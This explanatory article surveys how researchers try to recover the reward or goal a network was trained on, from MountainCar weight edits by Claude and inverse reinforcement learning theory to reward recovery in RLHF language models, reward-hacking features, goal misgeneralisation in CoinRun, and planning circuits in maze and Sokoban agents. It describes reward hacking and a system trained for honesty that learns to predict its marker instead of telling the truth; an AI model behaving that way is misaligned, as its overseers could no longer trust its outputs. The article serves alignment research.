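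*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) offers a more standardised comparison. Ten of its 42 tasks involve reading weights, and the reader may do calculations on them but may not run the network. On these ten, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470. Each model had only one or two runs per task. Runs that the monitoring software flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until someone reviewed them, so the true scores may be higher. The ten tasks range from finding induction heads to naming the environment in which a policy was trained, so a model's average may not reflect how well it can identify what a network was trained on. On Kundu's language test, for example, a reader that found every copying head and always answered "English" would get a respectable score while knowing almost nothing about the training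 data.

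## A mountain car trained on a misleading reward

None of the readers in those tests had to say how the developer had scored the network. Kundu ran another experiment with a network that failed because of how it had been scored. The task was MountainCar, a control problem in which a car in a valley has 200 steps to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The engine is too weak to overcome gravity on the steep part of the slope, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The ordinary reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag.

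### Five repairs and no guess at the reward

Training on the ordinary reward produced a network that chose between left, right and coasting almost at random. Kundu therefore trained it for two million steps on a different reward, which gave 10 points for each unit the car moved to the right in a valley 1.8 units wide. The resulting policy pushes right on every step. The car climbs part of the hill, rolls back and climbs again, and it never reached the flag in 1,024 test episodes.

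Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the network's 4,547 weights, the game's documentation and source code, and a record of one failed episode, then asked why the network failed and how to change its weights so that it would succeed. Claude had no tools, so it couldn't test anything. It correctly explained that the network always pushes right and that this can't get the car up the hill. One answer traced the fault to the last layer, where a bias of 0.121 towards "right" always decided the action. Claude hardly needed the weights to tell that the network always pushes right, though, because the record showed 200 pushes to the right in 200 steps.

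All five of Claude's edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. Each edit installed the textbook solution instead of repairing what the network had learned. It turned one hidden unit into a detector for the car's direction of travel and connected it so strongly to the outputs that the car now pushes whichever way it is already moving. Four of the edits were nearly identical and switched off the other units completely, so the five successes are less independent than they look.

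None of the attempts identified the reward, but identifying it wasn't part of the task, so they weren't failed attempts to recover the objective. The prompt was also misleading, because its source code contained the ordinary reward of −1 per step. Kundu says the real reward was "not knowable from the prompt".

A second network was supposed to land a spacecraft between two flags. Kundu had trained it on a reward that did not penalise hovering but penalised coming to rest as heavily as crashing, so it hovered until time ran out. In all five of its answers, Claude said that the network held its vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its height. Kundu confirmed this by measuring how strongly the network favoured the main engine, which changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed but only by 2.0 for each unit of height. Claude's best edit landed the craft between the flags 85.6% of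 the time. For that edit, Claude rebuilt from memory a landing program that comes with the simulator and scores 80.3% on the same test.

The lander's behaviour is a better clue to its reward than the car's. Endless hovering is so odd that a reader might suspect the developer had not penalised it. The penalty for coming to rest would be much harder to infer, because the lander never does so.

### A network that never had a reward

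Kundu also gave Claude a description of the game and a network whose weights were all zero, and asked it to fill in the weights in a single reply, again without tools. Claude's best MountainCar network reached the flag in all 100 test episodes, taking about 104 steps on average. Networks that Kundu trained on the ordinary reward for up to five million steps never reached it.

Nobody trained this network, so it has no training objective. Someone who opened the file might suspect this, since most of the weights are zero. But someone who only watched the car drive quickly to the flag could reasonably conclude that the developer had rewarded speed.

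For a different task, balancing a pole on a cart, Claude's network had six non-zero numbers out of 4,610. In one attempt, Claude explained that its numbers matched the solution to a standard engineering problem, minimising the sum of squared errors and squared effort. That sum is a kind of objective, but it was in Claude's explanation, not in the numbers, just as the programmer's purpose in the C file was in a comment. Doubling the sum would have led to the same six numbers.

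The repaired MountainCar network is an even odder case because its behaviour suggests a different reward from the one it was trained on. The smallest edit changed 1.5% of the weights and left the rest exactly as training on the rightward bonus had set them, but the car reaches the flag because of that change.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's policy, and usually a description of the environment, and looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

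If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount, a policy is optimal when it has the highest possible expected return:

$$G = R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots$$

Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. This is awkward because the same reward fits the failing car, the repaired car and any other car.

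Other rewards also fit the failing car's behaviour. It would be optimal if the developer had given the car a point for every push to the right, or a point for every step. The per-step reward fits because a car that never reaches the flag never ends the episode early. An algorithm therefore needs an extra rule for choosing between rewards. A common rule is to prefer the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

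The differences in potential described earlier, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move, leave still more rewards to choose from. Over the first three steps, with the usual discounting, they add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

After $T$ steps, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, or is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

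### Whether the bonus really was misleading

Kundu's bonus looks much like a difference in potential, since it depends on the change in the car's position. The paper's appendix gives a discount of 0.99 for such tasks. It doesn't specify whether Kundu kept the usual reward of −1 per step, or what reward a move to the left earned.

Suppose that moving left lost points at the same rate as moving right gained them. The flag is at position 0.5, so let the potential at position $x$ be $\Phi(x)=10(x-0.5)$, which is zero at the flag. The bonus for a move from $x$ to $x'$ is then

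$$10(x'-x)=\big[0.99\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\big]+0.1\,(x'-0.5)$$

The part in square brackets can't affect which policy is best. The rest is a penalty of at most 0.17 per step, equal to a tenth of the car's distance from the flag. (The car usually ends up slightly past 0.5, which makes a small difference on the last step.) If Kundu kept the −1 per step, the bonus would hardly have changed the problem.

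If moves to the left scored nothing, however, the bonus would not behave like a potential. A car could repeatedly climb and roll back, collecting points on every climb. With a potential, it would lose on the way down roughly what it had gained on the way up.

The rough totals below use the game's equations to compare the two ways of driving under each version, for a car that starts at rest at −0.5. They treat the 200-step limit as an interruption, as Kundu's training did, so a car that never reaches the flag keeps collecting rewards or penalties after step 200.

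| Version of the reward | Always push right | Rock back and forth to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Moving left loses points | 1 | 3 |
| Moving left scores nothing | 4 | 8 |
| Moving left loses points, and −1 per step | −99 | −68 |
| Moving left scores nothing, and −1 per step | −96 | −63 |

Rocking to the flag earns more than always pushing right in all four versions of the reward. In the second, rocking for ever and stopping just short of the flag each time would earn even more. The failing network is therefore not the best policy for the reward that trained it, whichever version Kundu used. Kundu describes it as stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse. In the first version, the long roll to the left loses about 5 points before the final climb earns about 6, so a training procedure that improves a policy little by little will encounter the loss long before it reaches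 the flag.

An algorithm that infers the reward by assuming the network is optimal can accept a reward of zero, one point per push or one point per step, but it has to reject the reward that Kundu used.

Equivalent rewards can also train very different networks. For the naming tests, Kundu trained another MountainCar network, adding a potential based on the car's energy to the reward. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but the network trained with the potential reached the flag in about 117 steps on average, while the networks trained without it never reached the flag.

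### How much a policy can reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove how much an observer could learn about a reward, given unlimited data and a correct assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. If the observer knows only that the agent always takes the best action, it can be certain of very little about the reward. Any reward that makes the same actions best would fit the data equally well, so the observer can't tell whether a bad action is slightly worse than the best one or disastrous.

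An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. Suppose it picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. Worse mistakes are then rarer, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. An observer who knows $\beta$ can determine the reward up to added potentials and one other kind of change, which alters the rewards for arriving in different states but keeps each action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 for arriving there have the same effect as rewards of 5 and 5. Knowing $\beta$ is a strong assumption, however, because an agent with half the $\beta$ and double the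 rewards would behave identically.

The ambiguity over uncertain results becomes a problem when somebody uses the recovered reward in a new environment. If the same action now always leads to the first state, it is worth 0 under one reward and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the recovered reward may assign that action any value. Someone who inferred a reward in a simulator and then used it to train a real robot could have this problem even if the simulator was only slightly wrong.

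They also consider states that an optimal agent never visits, where rewards can vary greatly as long as they don't become high enough to draw the agent in. If the hovering lander were optimal, someone watching it might be unable to tell whether the penalty for coming to rest was mild or severe.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these results assume a known link between reward and behaviour, which is the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop. They treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, meaning whatever procedure turns the reward into actions. Many such pairs fit the failing car:

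- a perfect planner that earns a point for every push to the right
- a planner that always chooses the worst action and loses a point for every push to the right
- a planner that pushes right whatever its reward is
- a planner that looks only one step ahead and has Kundu's bonus as its reward

The last pair includes the real reward. Pushing right always leaves the car further right one step later than any other choice would, so it is the best action for a completely short-sighted driver who cares about distance. But the car's movements can't show whether the driver is like this or is far-sighted and rewarded for pushing right. The first three pairs are also extremely simple, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. It tends to favour pairs that only restate the behaviour.

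One reply is that observers always know something about the agent. For example, an engineer who knows that reinforcement learning often gets stuck can allow for that. This knowledge narrows the possibilities, but the engineer didn't get it from watching this car.

Another reply is to watch the agent in several environments. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps, and suggest combining data from several. If the car had a stronger engine, for instance, pushing right would carry it to the flag. A competent agent that earned a point per step would stop before the flag, so an observer who saw the car reach it could rule out that reward.

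Testing in more environments works for an agent that can tell the engine has changed and adjusts to it. Kundu's network receives only the car's position and velocity, and its weights are fixed, so its behaviour in a new valley may show only that it still pushes right. More tests also can't distinguish a competent agent from one that pursues the opposite reward and gets every choice backwards, because the two behave the same everywhere.

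In Kundu's network, "right" scores highest because of a bias in the last layer. Claude found nothing that predicted where the car would go, and there's no reason to think the network contains a planner or a learned goal. But training on a point per push could have produced the same bias as training on distance, so we can't tell from the weights which reward the developer used.

### Reconstructing the rewards of language models

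Researchers have also tried to recover the rewards that language models were trained on. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original model.

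In theory, this is a much more promising case than the car. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, the new probabilities are

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

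$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 20% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. The first answer's reward must then be higher by $\lambda\ln4$, or about $1.4\lambda$. Someone with the models from before and after training could compare any two answers this way and recover the reward except for its scale and a constant for each prompt. This assumes that training found the best policy, which was false for the car.

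Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They then looked for a new reward function that scored the trained model's outputs above the original's toxic outputs by as wide a margin as possible. This function was a single layer of weights on top of the original model's internal numbers.

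On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These figures are slightly better than the true reward's accuracy, so the recovered function wasn't a copy of the true one, which would have made the same mistakes. According to the paper, each round of training also used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a labelled collection to stand in for "perfect demonstrations". A method given sentences already sorted by toxicity can learn to recognise toxicity without learning much about the language model.

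Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain models. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| With the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| With the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model's result is good evidence that the recovered reward can serve the same purpose as the true reward. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward barely changed it.

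The search for a reward had produced 60 versions, one after each round of training. Eight of the good ones classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them. That choice is useful for training another model, but an auditor can't use it to work out which reward trained this one.

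### From one reward to a distribution

Several of the same researchers later tried to measure this ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability for every reward in a family instead of choosing one. Each reward in the family is a weighted sum of features of the answer, $R(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers from a fixed language model and $\theta$ is the list of weights to be found. The prior treats all the features alike. For every prompt, Bou and colleagues pair an answer $y^+$ from the trained model with an answer $y^-$ from the original, and set the probability that the first is the preferred one to

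$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-))}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Bayes' rule then favours weights that make the trained model's answers look preferable. The pairs arrive in rounds, and the result of each round becomes the prior for the next. If the distribution narrows from round to round, Bou and colleagues count that as a reduction in ambiguity.

They also look for shortcuts. Adding irrelevant keywords to a prompt should make a sound estimate less certain, but may make one that relies on the keywords wrongly confident. Finally, they train the original model again with the average of the recovered rewards. The audit succeeds if the scores, the drift from the original model and the fall in toxicity all follow roughly the same course as in training with the true reward. Bou and colleagues report that all three did, and that the method also worked in a test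 on helpfulness.

The Bayesian approach is an improvement because an auditor can see where the estimate is unreliable. But a narrow distribution may not contain the true reward. More pairs would normally narrow it even if no weighted sum of these features matched the classifier that Bou and colleagues used. They describe a successful final stage as strong evidence of a "faithful and practically useful" account of the true training objective. "Practically useful" seems right, but "faithful" is harder to justify because different rewards can train a model to behave the same way.

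Researchers can even recover a reward from a language model that was trained without one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that training a model to imitate example answers is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, and show how to calculate a reward for every token from the finished model. Further training on these rewards made the models better at following instructions. But no developer had used the rewards to score the models during their original training, just as nobody had rewarded speed in Claude's handwritten car, though an observer might think somebody had.

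### When the reward is itself a network

Kundu's bonus can be described in one sentence, so anyone who recovered it would understand it immediately. But a reward model is a neural network, often a large one, so even an exact copy would be another set of weights to interpret. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) partly blame this difficulty for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through a quirk of the reward, such as a preference for long answers, without giving better answers. Developers who don't know what the reward model responds to can't easily tell what the language model has learned to exploit.

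Using a simpler function doesn't necessarily help. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a single layer of weights partly because people can read off which features it favours. But their features were numbers from inside a language model, so Olah's problem of missing variables applies again.

Beigi and colleagues try to solve it in two steps. First they train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group in which all the other answers come from the original model. The best possible score for this job is the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$, plus a constant for each prompt, so the network is estimating the quantity that would reveal the reward if training had found the best policy. Then they use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's last internal list of numbers as a combination of a few features out of a large learned collection. Since the final score is a weighted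 sum of those internal numbers, it splits into a contribution from each feature:

$$R(x,y)\approx c+\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is how much that feature raises or lowers the score, and $c$ is a constant. A researcher works out what a feature stands for by reading the answers that activate it most.

The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on them won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with models trained on the true rewards. The correlation is more direct evidence than a similar fall in toxicity, because it compares the two rewards. But the rewards could still disagree, and a quirk that affects only a few answers might barely change the correlation. Beigi and colleagues say that multiple rewards can produce the same policy, and that their method doesn't need to find the exact one, only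 one that explains how training changed the model.

To find features involved in reward hacking, they start with a small set of answers already known to be hacks. They flag any feature that raises the scores of those answers and contributes at least two standard deviations more to them than it usually does. The flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision, and further training with those features removed or penalised reduced the hacking. This gives developers a readable account of a problem they already have examples of. It is much less likely to reveal a quirk nobody has noticed, because there would be no examples to start from.

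## Game agents whose learned goal differs from their reward

An auditor who recovered a reward exactly, without the ambiguity Beigi and colleagues had to accept, could still be wrong about what the trained agent will do. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied too much for the agent to memorise routes, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

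*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a repeat of the experiment. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent can get the coin without seeking it, because the coin often lies on its path. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

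Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded outcome. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent just flounders. To separate the two, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,P(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,P(d)$$

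The first sum covers all the rewards $R$ the agent might be pursuing, and the second covers all the fixed rules $d$ it might be following. If the agent scores badly but is more likely to be pursuing a reward than following a fixed rule, it has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, a policy that walked straight to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a prior over rewards and quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

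### Knowing the reward and predicting wrongly

Kundu's bonus for the mountain car was a poor proxy for what the task required, but the reward in CoinRun was sound. An auditor who fully recovered the CoinRun reward would wrongly expect the agent to turn back for a coin it had passed. Someone who had only watched the agent go right in a few of the new levels would make better predictions.

The auditor couldn't have learned from the weights that the reward was for the coin, either. Suppose another developer had given 10 points for reaching the spot beside the right-hand wall instead. In the training levels, every attempt would have earned the same points at the same moment, so with the same random numbers the two developers would have ended up with identical networks. Once the coin moved, that network would work as intended for only one of them.

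Small changes to the training task greatly changed the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, so knowing the training task helps more in predicting this agent's behaviour than knowing the training objective.

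Even so, an auditor who knew the task and noticed that the coin was always by the wall would see that two goals fitted, but not which one the agent had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in such an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation, and applies it to systems that people train to be honest by marking their answers. Such a system may learn to predict the marker's verdict instead of telling the truth, even if the marker made no mistakes during training.

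Which goal a network learns seems to depend on which is easier to learn, and nobody has a simple rule for predicting that. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour more often than shape. They rewarded a third agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When keys were plentiful, it made detours to collect keys it would never need.

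In newer experiments, shape usually beat colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Twelve had a single target, and the rest had one target followed by another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score $s$ and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

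$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training.

Many of those preferences came from the first stage of training. After learning to find a second target, agents still favoured features of the first, even features that the second lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result. An auditor who perfectly recovered the final reward would miss all of this. Brown and Young could predict much of it with a simple model of how preferences change during training, but the model needs the training history, which isn't in the weights file.

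### A goal that may not be there

These goals all describe behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues would call them behavioural objectives, meaning the objectives that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from an agent's actions. For the CoinRun agent, that is something like "go right". Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because its behaviour perfectly maximises a reward for behaving like a brick. But only a network that searches through possible plans or outputs can have a learned goal, or mesa-objective, in their sense.

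In their example, an agent earns a point for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. If the agent contains a planner, the planner's goal might be "reach a door" or "reach something red". Both goals would earn a perfect score in these mazes, but the second could fail if the doors were blue. CoinRun is similar, except that the agent may have no planner. A habit of pressing "right" and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate a network with an objective of its own.

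The researchers examined one place where the agent's goal might be stored. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times. Anyone who read the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall, because the critic had learned to value that location, while the actor had learned to move in one direction.

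In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents using methods that relied on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this state didn't represent the coin, so there may be no representation of the coin to find in the network.

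If a policy is simple enough to read in full, it hardly matters whether it has an inner goal. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. It had learned to cross a room in which the goal and some lava never moved. Even before anyone moved the goal, a reader could see that the tests solved that one room but didn't amount to finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, although getting stuck better fits Langosco and colleagues' description of a capability failure.

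Deep networks are too large to read like that, so researchers look inside them for particular things, such as numbers that record a target's location or a plan of moves the agent hasn't made yet. Finding a target or a plan doesn't establish that the network also stores an objective, which would be a standard the network uses to rank plans or outcomes.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes, and the agent reached it in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner 82.4% of the time using only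 three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the square where the two routes divided. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by.

About halfway through the network there are 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that lit up where the cheese was. A match like this could be a coincidence or a by-product, so they tested whether the network used it:

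1. They ran the network on one maze and noted its most likely move where the routes divided.
2. They ran it on a second maze and copied the values of the eleven channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, with the copied values in place of the channels' own.

The most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry some other information too.

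Mini and colleagues then wrote in a position by hand, without using the second maze. They set one of the 32,768 numbers in that part of the network to 5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer it to squares far from its usual route to the top right. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the typical probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all eleven channels raised this to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

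Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. They clearly represent a target, and the edits show that later parts of the network steer the agent towards whatever position the channels encode. But a network trained to avoid cheese would also have to track the cheese's position. Changing the channels is like overwriting the address to which a program sends its results, which redirects the results but doesn't explain why the program sends them.

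Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it hadn't seen any. If the vector measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have had the opposite effect, but it made no difference.

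### Plans in a box-pushing game

The evidence for planning is much stronger in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a network had learned to plan even though it was "model-free", meaning it had no built-in simulator of the game to plan with. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

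First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one piece of information in a network's activity. Here, the probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off a given square. Each layer holds a list $g$ of 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each of five answers $k$ (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has a list of weights $w_k$ and calculates the score $w_k\cdot g$. It picks the answer with the highest score. The right answer only becomes known later in the game, but probes trained on the network's activity did far better than ones trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

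Next, Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change as the network ran. The arrows formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a promising route turned out to be blocked, the arrows moved to a longer one. When they held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

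The last step was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one, and normally the agent took the short one. They then altered the activity at chosen squares,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

using the probe's weights for "never" on the short route and for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. With edits to the third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, although the results for these varied widely.

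Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a similar edit on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. The edit changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so something in the network besides the plan itself evidently replaces bad plans.

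Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored objective in a game-playing network. They trained a probe to find the value the network placed on each plan, but the probe didn't work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose by comparing the values of several plans.

### An objective without the step penalty

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a group with several of the same members, reached a different conclusion about the same network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they found they could read the plan without probes. Fifty-nine of the network's 96 channels were "path channels", each of which stood for movement in one or more directions. A high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would go that way from there. When they wiped the path channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%.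 Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew what the channels meant, they could read part of the planning method from the weights, which is about as close as anyone has come to decompiling a learned planner. In a channel for moving right, certain weights copy a square's value to the next square, which extends the route. Other weights make routes grow backwards from the targets or turn corners. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. To check this account, they multiplied the route-growing weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

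Taufeeque and colleagues say the network settles whether agents with learned objectives of their own exist. In their view, the values in the path channels act as the objective, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent takes the option with the higher value. But this objective differs from the reward. In training, every step took 0.1 points off the agent's reward, and the path channels contain no such penalty. The agent still tends to choose short routes, because routes grow at a limited speed and a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Somebody inferring the reward from ordinary play would probably include a penalty for each step, which was part of the training reward but isn't part of how the agent chooses.

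There is excellent evidence that the network forms a plan and a good case that it searches, but it is less clear whether it stores an objective. Hubinger and colleagues require the network to represent its objective explicitly, and here the preference for boxes on targets is spread across the weights that start, extend and erase routes. A more demanding test would change the standard for choosing routes without changing the planner. For example, researchers could add a penalty for each square and check whether the agent then takes the shortest route even when the planner completes a longer one first.

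Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. Probes recovered a rough map from its internal activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, along with some of its coming moves. Its actual moves broadly agreed with this map. However, the prompt supplied the goal, so finding it with probes provides little evidence about any goal left over from training. The model's behaviour may reveal more about such a goal. When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for reliably attributing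 goals to such systems.

### Reward as a cause of habits

TurnTrout, who supervised the maze study as Alexander Turner, thinks it's a mistake to expect the reward to turn up inside a network as its goal. The argument starts from what reward does in training. In the simplest algorithm of the kind used for CoinRun, each action $a$ that the agent takes in a situation $s$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

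$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,G\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to that action, $\eta$ is the step size, and $G$ is the reward that followed. If the agent gets the coin, $G$ is 10, and the update makes the actions that led there more likely in similar situations. If it gets nothing, $G$ is 0 and nothing changes. The reward only sets the size of the update. The network never receives it as an input, and it has no particular reason to form a representation of it.

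TurnTrout describes reward as chiselling grooves into an agent. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation was active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it won't necessarily want anyone to press it, because training never strengthened that desire. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people care about food, friends and many other things, and some choose not to have children.

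This argument allows for learned goals. TurnTrout expects capable agents to steer towards outcomes such as tidy rooms, and argues only that the reward itself won't usually be the outcome they care about most. The Sokoban network fits this view quite well, since it seems to plan without the step penalty. The CoinRun agent fits too, since pressing "right" was one of the actions that came before every coin.

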